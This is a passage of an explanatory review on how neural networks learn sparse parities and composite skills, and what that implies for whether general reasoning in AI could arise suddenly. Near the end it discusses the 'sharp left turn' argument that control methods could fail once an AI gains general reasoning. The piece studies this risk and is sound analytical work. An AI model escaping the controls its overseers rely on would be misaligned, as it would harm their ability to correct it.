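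These models probably don't carry out the original steps one after another in successive layers. Even a one-layer transformer sometimes succeeded, and for a fixed number of weights, wider networks did better than deeper ones. Prime values of m were harder. Models were less likely to internalize totals modulo 11 and 13 than totals modulo 14, 15 or 16, possibly because a network can split a total modulo 15 into totals modulo 3 and 5 and compute them in parallel, which is impossible for a prime.

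Internalization made the models less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues tested them on sequences whose sums were unusually distributed. Models that wrote out every step lost little or no accuracy, but many that answered directly did much worse than on ordinary sequences. In the two runs examined in detail, accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs fell further as the researchers removed more steps. These models had learned shortcuts that agree with the rule on typical inputs, rather than the rule itself.

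### Where the steps could come from

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the rule and wrote the steps themselves. For a sparse parity, a few dozen examples that show the value of x₁x₂ are enough to reveal the first two hidden positions. One could therefore object that the results only show that a learner can find a rule when someone who knows it provides the intermediate answers.

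A model probably needs guidance on which intermediate steps to write, as well as space to write them. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that space alone gives a transformer no advantage on tasks with high globality if training rewards only its final answer. They prove this for the same variant of the loop task.

Human text can supply intermediate steps, since it contains many worked solutions. But Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that correct steps may not be enough if they come from several people. They consider two sources that always reach the same final answer by different steps. Learning from either source alone is easy. But if the sources cover different questions, and it is hard to predict which source covers which, no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, under cryptographic assumptions. This is true even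 if every training example names its source.

The proof uses chains of linear thresholds, like those in Malach's work, rather than parities. Joshi and colleagues also show that a small set of examples from one source can restore efficient learning in a related setting where the sources are mixed at random. Another remedy is to let the learner choose which questions to send to each source. Developers of language models already do some of this sorting. The NuminaMath-CoT dataset, for instance, contains solutions from school exercises, olympiads and online forums, rewritten in a uniform format.

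Text also contains explanations of different lengths, and training on such a mixture can replace the schedule for removing steps. In the 25-bit parity experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues mixed examples from all stages of the schedule, and the network learned as well as when the stages came in order. They also trained transformers on a mixture of long and short chains, with a hint about the length of each answer. The same model could then answer directly or write out every step, and when it wrote them out it could do better on unfamiliar inputs than a model trained by removing steps. The researchers still wrote the steps in these experiments, but they did not have to schedule their removal.

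### A model's own successful attempts

A model can also learn from steps it generates itself, if it sometimes gets them right. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested this on the product of all n bits. A share p of their training sequences contained every partial product, and the rest contained only the answer. They first trained a transformer to predict the next token, then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the correct ones more likely.

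With n = 50 and p = 0.25, the transformer did no better than guessing after about 13 million sequences of ordinary training, if it always chose the most likely next token. It had nevertheless learned the long chains. It generated them a quarter of the time, always correctly, and guessed a short answer the rest of the time. When its answers were sampled at random according to their probabilities, accuracy was therefore

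0.25 + 0.75 × ½ = 62.5%

The calculation also explains why the long chains did not appear when the model always chose the most likely token. A long chain always begins with x₁, and a guessed short answer equals x₁ half the time, so x₁ is the most likely first token. After x₁, the model continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). For p = 0.25, these are 40% and 60%, so the model stops after x₁ and is right half the time. Continuing is likelier than stopping only when p is above ⅓, which matches the threshold in the experiments.

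Reinforcement learning raises p because long answers are correct more often. If training keeps only the correct answers, all the long ones remain but only half the short ones do, so the ratio of long to short answers doubles. One round raises p from 25% to 40%, which crosses the threshold. It takes six rounds starting from 1% and 19 starting from one in a million. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after the model trained on only a handful of sequences.

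This improvement looks sudden if one checks only the model's most likely answer, but randomly sampling its answers would have revealed the ability earlier. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the pattern for a simpler model made of linear predictors, with a reward based on every step. Their theorem allows p to shrink as n grows, but not exponentially.

They found similar behaviour when they trained transformers to multiply. When 10% or 25% of the training examples showed the full working, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on some problem sizes from about zero to 100%. But on seven-digit numbers with 10% full working, it failed in all three runs because the model had not yet learned the long solutions. In these experiments, reinforcement learning could make success common only if the model already succeeded occasionally.

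They also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which showed the intermediate steps. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with the steps shown in every example. Reinforcement learning quickly closed this gap and then improved the model further. The later gains probably came from the model's training before it saw the school problems, since its solutions no longer resembled those in the school data.

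### Half-trained teachers

A partly trained network can also provide easier targets than the final rule. In distillation, a smaller "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher with 50,000 hidden units on a parity of 6 bits out of 100. A student with 100 units then learned from one earlier version of the teacher for a million steps before switching to the final version.

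| Teacher's training steps | Stage of the teacher's sudden improvement | Student reached 100% accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | beginning | no |
| 10.2 million | middle | yes |
| 10.8 million | end | no |

Midway through the teacher's improvement, its answers correlate with each of the six hidden bits separately. The true labels do not, so the useful signal comes entirely from the teacher's mistakes and disappears once the teacher has learned the parity. Panigrahi and colleagues used settings that turned the teacher's outputs into nearly definite answers, so the student saw almost nothing of how confident the teacher was.

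A student trained this way provably needs about 2ᵏn² examples for a fixed level of accuracy, while learning from the labels takes at least on the order of n^(k−1). With n = 100 and k = 6, that is 640,000 examples compared with 10 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof uses large batches, but the experiments used one example at a time.

The method also helped with language. On sentences from an artificial grammar, students learned best from the version of the teacher saved midway through a rapid fall in its loss, when it relied most on neighbouring words. Students that learned from a series of saved versions of the teacher also became better at filling in missing words in text from Wikipedia and books.

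Nobody has to design these intermediate targets, but the teacher first has to learn the rule without them, which took more than 10 million steps for the six-bit parity. A half-trained teacher therefore lets another network learn the rule with less training, but does not help the first network learn it.

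## Many skills learned together: smooth totals and sudden parts

The networks in the previous sections each learned a single rule, so a plateau on that rule was also a plateau in the total loss. A language model learns many things from the same text, and its total loss usually falls smoothly. Many sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth total loss doesn't show that the model learned each thing gradually.

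### Five hundred parities in one network

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* with a problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input begins with control bits, one for each parity the network has to learn, followed by n random bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which hidden set the label depends on. For example, the label might be x₂x₅x₇ when the first control bit is on and x₁x₂x₈ when the second is on.

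In their main experiment, they trained two-layer ReLU networks on a mixture of 500 three-bit parity tasks with n = 100. The i-th most common task appeared with a frequency proportional to i^(−1.4), so the most common task made up about 35% of the examples, the tenth 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, as it does for a single parity, and it generally dropped earlier for more common tasks. The average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

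To see why, measure the loss in bits, so that guessing a yes-or-no answer costs 1 and a confident correct answer costs 0. If pᵢ is the share of examples that belong to task i, then

total loss = Σᵢ pᵢ × (loss on task i)

The loss on a task is about 1 before the network learns it and about 0 afterwards. The total loss is therefore roughly the combined share of the tasks the network has not yet learned.

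Here are five tasks with made-up frequencies. Suppose the network needs 6,000 examples of a task to learn it, and then learns it instantly.

| Task | Share of examples | Examples of all tasks seen when it is learned | Total loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15,000 | 0.60 |
| B | 24% | 25,000 | 0.36 |
| C | 16% | 37,500 | 0.20 |
| D | 12% | 50,000 | 0.08 |
| E | 8% | 75,000 | 0 |

After 50,000 examples the total loss has fallen by 92%, but the network is still at chance on task E. The individual drops are easy to see in the total with five tasks, but with 500 most are far too small to see. Learning the hundredth task, for example, lowers the total by only 0.0005. Real drops also take some time, so they overlap.

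The frequencies determine the shape of the curve. If pᵢ is proportional to i^(−(α+1)) and the network has learned the m most common tasks, the combined share of the rest is roughly proportional to m^(−α). If the time needed to learn a task is proportional to 1/pᵢ, the network learns about T^(1/(α+1)) tasks in T steps, and so

total loss ∝ T^(−α/(α+1))

This is a power law, the type of curve that researchers have measured in large language models. In the experiment α was 0.4, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. One reason is that rare tasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning times proportional to pᵢ^(−0.81). Accounting for this raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The formula also assumes infinitely many rare tasks, and the loss falls faster when the list stops at 500.

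Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn much of what they know this way. Under their "quantization hypothesis", knowledge and skills come in indivisible units ("quanta"), networks learn the most frequently useful units first, and the frequencies follow a power law. They showed with multitask sparse parity that such a process can produce smooth curves, but they built the units and the power law into the data.

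### Predicting later skills from the first

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem*, replaced the network with a formula simple enough to solve exactly:

f = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢgᵢ

The function gᵢ equals the parity of task i when control bit i is on, and zero otherwise. Training changes only the numbers aᵢ and bᵢ. Since only one gᵢ is nonzero on any input, learning one task has no effect on the others. Let r be the product aᵢbᵢ as a fraction of its correct value, and r₀ its value at the start. Then

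r = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) · e^(−c·pᵢ·t))

where t is the training time and c depends on the learning rate and the size of the labels. Growth starts slowly and then speeds up, as in the product network of Barak and colleagues. If r₀ is 0.0001, r takes 6.3 units of time to reach 5% and another 5.9 to reach 95%, where one unit is 1/(c·pᵢ). A task that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

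The formula already contains the correct parities, whereas a real network has to find the hidden bits. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by slowing the model by a factor of 22, chosen to match a network trained on a single task. Without further adjustment, the slowed model predicted approximately when a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units would begin to learn each of five tasks. Each task was the parity of three bits out of 32, and the frequency of task i was proportional to i^(−1.6). The first task made up 59% of the examples and the fifth 4.5%, so the fifth should take 13 times as long.

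They made similar predictions for the amount of data and the size of the network, calibrating each on one task:

| What limits learning | Calibrated value | Implied for the first task | Implied for all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 800 of each task | about 1,350 in total | about 17,700 in total |
| Hidden units | 4 per task | 4 | 20 |

The predictions for network size were the least reliable, because small networks sometimes used their few hidden units on a rare task instead of a common one. Networks also took longer to finish learning each task than the model predicted, because their hidden units learned at different speeds. In a separate test, the times at which a transformer began to improve on each of five tasks followed the predicted power law.

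A sudden improvement can therefore be predictable from how often the skill appears and how long an earlier skill took to learn. But all five tasks were equally hard, and none helped with another. A factor calibrated on three-bit parities would greatly underestimate the time needed to learn a ten-bit one. The model also leaves out skills that build on others.

### Leaving out the simple tasks

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) trained a network on four simple tasks and a fifth that combined them. Each simple task was a parity of four bits out of 64, and no two tasks shared a bit. In the composite task, all four control bits were on and the label was the parity of all 16 bits used by the simple tasks.

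They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal amounts of all five tasks. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, most of them within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the simple tasks can solve the composite one by multiplying four values it already computes. In terms of leap complexity, learning the simple tasks already reveals every hidden bit in the composite task.

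In the chain-of-thought experiments, each example included the intermediate results for its own input. Here the simple tasks appeared as separate examples with different inputs, and no example included a partial answer to a composite question. A varied training set can therefore help a model learn a hard rule even if nobody has written out the steps.

The simple tasks may help partly because the first hidden layer can compute the four simple parities and the second can multiply them. Depth did help. Only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task, and those learned it more slowly. But networks with one hidden layer also did better with the simple tasks than without them, so Michaud and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit does not come from combining earlier results in a later layer. The simple tasks may also reveal which 16 positions matter.

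They describe the problem as "fairly contrived" and do not claim that most real skills behave this way. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

### Hierarchical parities and shortcuts

Knowing only some parts of a composite parity does not improve a network's predictions. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, studied tasks where partial knowledge does help. In their "hierarchical sparse parity", tasks form a tree with an ordinary parity at the root. Every other task combines the answer of the task above it with a new parity using NAND, which returns −1 if both of its inputs are +1, and +1 otherwise. The network receives the random bits and a label identifying the task, but no information about the tree.

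They first removed the tree and trained a network on 64 separate two-bit parities, with frequencies proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The loss on each task fell sharply, but the frequency-weighted total fell over a span 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. The network generally learned more common tasks earlier. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean learning exactly in order of frequency. In four other runs, with new starting weights or with the frequencies assigned to different tasks, it was between −0.63 and −0.77. Frequency therefore predicts the order well but not completely, even when every task is a parity of two bits.

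A second experiment used 32 tasks, each the NAND of one private bit and a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. Each part is +1 half the time. The best possible loss depends on which parts the network has found:

| Parts the network has found | What it can predict | Best possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +1 is right 75% of the time | 0.81 bits |
| One | the answer is certain if that part is −1, and a coin toss if it is +1 | 0.5 bits |
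| Both | everything | 0 bits |

On one task that the paper covers in detail, the network learned the private bit at about step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits until the network learned the shared parity, at about step 12,550 by the same measure. This was a single run, but the height of the plateau matches the calculation. NAND equals the maximum of its two inputs after their signs are reversed, so learning one input alone lowers the loss, and the task has two stages.

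Whether networks use the tree depends on how often they see each task. Minniti and colleagues trained three networks on trees with two levels and compared when they learned each "parent" task and the "child" task built on it:

| How much more often the child task appeared | Cases where the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

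The functions were the same in all three conditions. When the child tasks were much more common, most networks appear to have learned them without first learning the parent. A model of the loss that allowed this had a typical error of 0.07 bits, about half that of a model in which the parent had to be learned first. In a larger tree of 60 tasks, a task's learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to its frequency, and each extra level of the tree added only about 14% to the learning time.

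The definition of a function therefore doesn't determine how a network learns it. A simple part learned first under one mixture of data can be learned later under another. But the child tasks here were easy enough to learn directly. The 16-bit composite parity was too hard for that, and the networks depended on the simple tasks to learn it.

### How attention patterns form in stages

Stages also appear within a single task. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in a random sequence. A transformer's attention heads select the earlier positions it copies information from. The next symbol depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four whose influence decreased with distance.

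An efficient solution assigns each of the three heads to a different group, but the heads were not divided this way early in training. By step 60, all three heads were attending mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own. During the first stage, the transformer's predictions were close to those of a transformer that could see only the last four symbols. Later they came close to the predictions of a transformer that could see the last eight, and finally to those of one that could see the last 12.

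The three stages depended on the groups differing in importance. When all the groups were equally important, the transformer learned one pattern and then the other two together. If all the heads started out identical, it never got beyond the first pattern, because nothing could make one head behave differently from the rest. With less training data, it completed fewer stages before it began overfitting.

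Yüksel and colleagues connect these stages to the saddle-to-saddle dynamics described earlier. In this task the three influences add together, so their sizes determine the order and no group has to come first.

### Whether language models hide sudden steps

Nobody has a complete list of the skills in ordinary text, so it is harder to tell whether a language model's smooth loss consists of sudden steps. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply between one model size and the next, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

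The quantization hypothesis fits both patterns. A sharp drop would mean that a token depends on one skill, and a gradual improvement that it depends on several. But gradual curves would also appear if the learning itself were gradual, so they can't confirm the hypothesis. Some of the sharp drops could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run for each model size. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

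They also looked for the skills themselves by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the weights of the smallest model. Many groups were easy to interpret, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the loss curve predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1, so the rough agreement on text is weak evidence.

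Minniti and colleagues tested more directly whether skills are simply present or absent. They trained a small transformer to write numbers in English words and measured how much each training step helped each prediction. They then approximated these measurements with 13 units, each of which either applied to a prediction or did not. These units accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation, depending on the layer, compared with 75% to 79% for 13 units that could apply partially or have negative effects. On-or-off skills therefore describe a good part of this model's training, but far from all of it.

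Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes without deciding in advance what the skills were. They divided the loss in two ways. They followed each token separately, and they split each change in its loss according to the direction in which the weights had moved. For a small movement, the split is approximately

change in loss = Σ over directions of (slope in that direction × distance moved)

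with a correction for the curvature of the loss. For the directions, they chose those in which the loss curved most strongly at successive points in training. They then grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters (weights) to add three-digit numbers. The relevant skills are known to be producing each digit of the answer and carrying a 1 from the column on that digit's right.

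| What the grouping used | Largest share of carrying examples in any group | Groups whose main change came after the total loss had levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| The loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| The loss split by direction | 97% | 36% |

The whole loss was enough to separate the digits but not to identify carrying. One token can depend on both the digit skill and carrying, and their effects overlap in its loss curve.

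Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter transformer trained on English Wikipedia. They found groups of tokens that share a grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some of these groups, the loss along particular directions changed abruptly while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth.

These results show that smooth loss in a language model can hide faster changes, but not that it always does. The percentages in the last column of the table do not measure how abrupt the changes were. The method dates a "breakthrough" to the moment when a curve's rate of change shifts most, and every curve, even a gentle one, has such a moment. The 36% figure therefore measures how often the main change came late, while the evidence that changes were abrupt comes from the curves. Both models were small, and the method needs many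 saved copies of a model, which takes a lot of resources at larger scales. It is still unknown which directions are best.

### The order in which language models learn

If large models learn skills in a predictable order, we might be able to forecast which comes next. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this with models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave 91 tasks to about 20 saved versions of each model. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as changing "run" to "running" or capitalizing a letter. The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". By their main definition, a model had learned a task once it answered at least 80% of the questions exactly right.

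Models learned the skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models and a minimum of 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words and letters, then translation and factual knowledge, and finally harder reasoning. But when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can pass this relative mark without being able to do the task.

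They also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks they had left out of the calculation. They recorded the model's internal activity when it answered each task correctly, then estimated each missing curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions had an average R² (where 1 is perfect) of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

This method reconstructs how a skill developed and does not predict a skill that no model yet has. The recordings use only correct answers, so the model must already be able to do the task. The method also uses the other tasks' results from the whole training run. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, and two rising curves will correlate to some extent even if they are unrelated. The typical error, between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy, is easier to interpret. This error rose to between 19 and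 32 points when the calculation used only simple tasks, so the learning curves of the parts are a poor guide to when a model will be able to combine them.

### Why an order does not prove dependence

In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its parts. They learned it before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. The parts, at least as Liu and colleagues measured them, were therefore not always necessary. The researchers state that their list of dependencies describes how they constructed the tasks, and that they make no claim about how the models solve them.

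Even the 54 cases that fit the expected order don't show that the models needed the simpler skill. In multitask sparse parity, networks learn the tasks in a fairly stable order because some tasks are more common, even though no task helps with any other. The attention patterns form in a stable order because some have more influence on the answer. In ordinary text, simple operations are probably more common and easier than combinations of them, so we would expect different language models to learn skills in a similar order even if they learned each skill separately.

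Two kinds of experiment provide better evidence. One changes how often the model sees each skill. When Minniti and colleagues made the child tasks more common, the order of learning reversed. The other leaves the simple skill out of training. In the 16-bit parity experiment, no network learned the composite task without it. Removing a skill from ordinary text is much harder, because it appears in many forms and the model could learn it from those that remain.

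It is easier to change what a model learns beforehand. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares models that start with ordinary text to models that first train on formal derivations, and examines the order in which they later learn 17 simple language tasks. This comparison can show whether earlier training changes the order or speeds up later learning. To show that one skill depends on an earlier one, researchers would have to compare models whose early training differed only in whether it taught the earlier skill.

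## What the results imply for a compact algorithm of general reasoning

Some people who work on AI risk expect general reasoning to appear in AI systems suddenly. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. General reasoning has a compact core, a short algorithm that underlies good thinking in every field.
2. The core is of little use until it is complete.
3. Gradient descent acquires such things abruptly.

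If all of these are true, a system could fail every test of general reasoning until shortly before it reasons very well. Sparse parity has all three features. The rule is compact, knowing part of it doesn't help, and most networks learn it after a long plateau. But the same theory supports an argument against a sudden jump. Which argument applies depends on how closely general reasoning resembles a parity.

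### Why some people expect a jump

Soares compares capabilities to an "attractor well", a region that many paths lead into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and in his view a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about sharing out apples. A system that slides far enough into the well starts to handle situations far outside its training. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects the methods that kept the system under control to fail at that point.

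His main evidence is human evolution. Humans can, for example, fly much faster and higher than other animals and carry much more cargo, although natural selection never favoured skill at building rockets. He adds that he doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself. Humans outstrip other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds.

Soares's position doesn't quite match the three premises. An attractor well has slopes leading into it, while the loss surface around a parity is almost flat. He also writes that a system needn't fall far into the well to do impressive things, since humans are not especially lawful thinkers in absolute terms. A partly formed core would then already be useful, which contradicts the second premise. He predicts a jump in how well abilities carry over to new situations, which could happen without a plateau in the training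 loss.

A stricter version of the argument treats generality as all-or-nothing. Its supporters compare generality to Turing completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory, which a computing system either has or lacks. They see general intelligence as a planning procedure that can use any new concept the system forms. Animals have to eat a new kind of fruit to learn what it is good for, whereas a person who hears the rules of a new game can work out a strategy before playing. Supporters argued in 2023 that language models had a vast number of ready-made methods but no procedure for inventing new ones.

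These supporters accept that training might assemble the procedure gradually, and they compare its completion to grokking. The finished procedure could also have little influence on the system's behaviour at first, so the visible jump would come later. Learning would then be gradual in the weights but not in the loss, and the core would not be learned in parts. Barak and colleagues found this pattern for a single parity.

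Critics argue that the comparison with Turing completeness supports the opposite conclusion. Very simple systems are Turing complete, and computers became Turing complete decades ago without becoming good planners. Their usefulness today comes mostly from speed, memory and software, all of which can improve by degrees. Another comparison is with the sum 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which equals 2 when r = 0.5, 10 when r = 0.9 and 100 when r = 0.99, and has no finite value at r = 1. If r measured how reliably one useful thought leads to another, ability would rise sharply as r approached 1, even though r rose steadily and every increase helped.

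### Why others expect learning in parts

The opposing argument starts from the fact that gradient descent can't find a large parity, because no simpler rule along the way improves the predictions. So if training does find an algorithm, simpler algorithms must have led to it, each easy enough to find and each lowering the loss. By this argument, a core of reasoning could be learned only through such steps, and they would show up as signs of progress during training.

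People who argue this way still think that language models may learn to solve complex problems with the help of easier ones, though perhaps by methods that are longer or less efficient than the best ones. A model could then reason well without ever containing the compact core.

A related view is that there is no deep core to discover. Today's systems automate small parts of AI research, and on this view later ones will automate larger and more complex parts. This could happen quickly, without a long period of little apparent progress first. One reply is that the ability to automate AI research would be a deep core, since it would make many other abilities easier to acquire. The two sides partly mean different things by "core", which can be either a new mechanism or a large improvement in mechanisms that AI systems already have. The parity results are mainly relevant to the first meaning.

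If training found a rule, we also need to know how large a leap the available computing power allows before concluding that training found it in small parts. Gradient descent learns small parities even though they have no useful parts, so the argument excludes only leaps too large for that computing power.

### How large a leap a training run can afford

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning a function with leap L takes about n^L operations. For n = 10,000, this is 10²⁴ operations when L = 6 and 10²⁸ when L = 7. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. By this formula, 10²⁶ operations would be enough to learn a function with leap 6 but not one with leap 7.

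The largest models may have taken more operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replies that the figure covers "most" models, so the strongest may be exceptions, and guesses that a future model might take 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Even that many operations would be too few for a leap of 7.

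The answer depends much more on n than on the exact size of the run:

| Number of inputs n | Largest leap within 10²⁶ operations | Operations it takes | Operations for the next leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| 1,000 | 8 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 6 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 10²⁴ | 10³⁰ |

It isn't obvious what n should be for a language model. In the theory, n is the total number of inputs, relevant and irrelevant. A partly trained model searches among features it has already learned, and nobody knows how many of those are plausible candidates at a given moment. The figure of 10,000 is close to the number of values that a large model passes from one layer to the next for each token (12,288 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model).

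The formula also underestimates the computation needed, because it assumes about n operations per example and a large language model uses trillions. Nesov guesses that some recent Claude Opus models have about 450 billion active weights (those used to process each token). At six operations per weight, the usual rule of thumb, each token takes 2.7 trillion operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations can process about 37 trillion tokens. A leap of L takes about n^(L−1) examples, which for n = 10,000 is 10¹² when L = 4 and 10¹⁶ when L = 5. The run could therefore learn a rule with a leap of at most 4. If only one token in a thousand were relevant to the rule, the limit would fall to 3.

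Reusing data could ease a shortage of examples. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about n^(L/2) examples are enough if a learner can go over the same ones repeatedly. For a leap of 6, that is 10¹² examples. But each further pass takes computing time, so reuse doesn't remove the limit on operations.

### How loosely the theory transfers

All of these figures rest on a conjecture about a much simpler setting. The conjecture assumes independent inputs, the squared loss, a fully connected network with random starting weights, and a small, fixed number of relevant inputs. Transformers trained on text meet none of these conditions. The conjecture also leaves out constant factors, which could easily change the largest feasible leap by one.

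Some of the differences make learning easier. Text is far from uniformly random, it often contains written-out steps, and language models choose among many tokens rather than two labels. Any of these can lower the leap of a rule, as biased inputs do for a parity. A rule with a leap of 10 on random bits might have a leap of 2 on ordinary text. Training may therefore find a skill that the budget would rule out on random bits, but only if something in the data or the task makes that skill easier to learn.

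Other differences make learning harder. When many inputs matter, as they probably do in text, even a function with a leap of 1 may be very hard to learn. Abbe and colleagues expect the leap to remain relevant in less contrived cases than their example, but they haven't shown that it does. One of their experiments gives some evidence that the theory extends beyond simple monomials. They trained a five-layer network on a weighted sum of two products of smoothed inputs. The first product had two inputs, and the second had the same two plus three others. The network went through a short plateau before finding the first two inputs and a longer one before finding the other three.

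The calculation partly supports the opposing argument. Under almost any reasonable assumptions, training couldn't make a leap of 20, so it could have found the core only through smaller leaps. But the calculation is also consistent with abrupt learning. Suppose a model with n = 10,000 has learned everything that takes a leap of 5 or less. A leap of 6 then takes about 10,000 times as many steps as a leap of 5. If the run is just long enough to include it, that skill stays on a plateau for nearly the whole run.

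The limit also moves as computing power grows. For n = 10,000, a leap of 7 takes 100 times as many operations as a run of 10²⁶. Someone who expects a jump can therefore reply that a core with no useful parts will still be learned, only later. Increasing the leap by one multiplies the operations needed by 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so developers might see no sign of the core through many increases in scale and then acquire it in the next one. This reply works only for a core just beyond the current limit, and it gives no reason to think that general reasoning lies there.

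### A small leap can carry a large gain

Learning in small leaps doesn't guarantee that the benefits arrive gradually, because the leap ignores the sizes of the coefficients. Consider

y = 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

Each monomial adds one new bit, so the leap is 1. But the squared coefficients are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 1, so the last term accounts for 97% of the function's variance. It also determines the sign of y, because the other three terms add up to at most 0.3 in absolute value.

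| Terms the network has learned | Squared loss | Share of signs it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 50% |
| x₁ | 1.02 | 50% |
| x₁ and x₁x₂ | 1.01 | 50% |
| The three short terms | 1.00 | 50% |
| All four | 0 | 100% |

When the network is three quarters of the way through the list, its loss has fallen by 3% and it still predicts the sign no better than chance. If only the sign is scored, this function is a four-bit parity.

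The small terms nevertheless make the function far easier to learn. With n = 10,000, the leap formula gives about 10,000 steps for this function and 10¹² for the parity alone. Making the short terms weak slows learning far less than removing them. In the equal staircase, the last weight grew like t⁸/128 early in training. With coefficients of 0.1 on the first three terms, it grows like 10⁻⁷t⁸/128, so it takes about 7.5 times as long to reach the same small size, for any n.

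This function fully satisfies the opposing argument, that a network must learn through useful parts, because training reaches it through simpler functions that each lower the loss. It also fits the prediction of a jump, since nearly all the benefit comes at the end. The argument is therefore compatible with a sudden gain, as long as a 1% improvement in the loss counts as useful.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is ambiguous in the same way. What a species can achieve would rise sharply if it gained a core that its ancestors lacked and whose parts are useless on their own. It would also rise sharply if chimpanzees had most of the parts, each of some use to them, and the last part were worth far more than the others. Evolution doesn't use gradients either, so it provides little evidence about how gradient descent would find the last part. Critics of Soares have also suggested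 that culture produced much of the rise, in which case that much of it would reflect accumulated knowledge rather than the abilities of a single brain.

A lone parity would give less warning than the unequal staircase. With a lone parity, no test of predictions would show progress during the plateau, though the weights might. With the staircase, three small drops in the loss come before the large one. Someone who knew which terms to look for could measure each of them and see that only one bit was missing. But a 1% drop in the loss on one skill would be invisible in a language model's total loss, and researchers who didn't know that the small terms led to the large one would have no reason to track them.

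### Compactness alone settles nothing

The premise that reasoning has a compact core is nearly irrelevant to whether it would be learned in a jump. The equal staircase is a slightly longer rule than the parity on the same four bits, yet for n = 10,000 the leap formula gives about 100 million times fewer steps for learning it. The parity is harder to learn because it has no useful parts, which is not true of compact rules in general. Many others, such as "the label equals x₁", are easy to learn.

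A rule with a short description can still be hard to find by search. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give the example of a program only ten characters long. If each character can be any of 128 symbols, there are 1.2 × 10²¹ candidates. A few examples would be enough to identify the right program, but a computer that tried the candidates in order would take far too long to reach it. A one-page core of reasoning code would be compact by any ordinary standard but hopeless to find this way.

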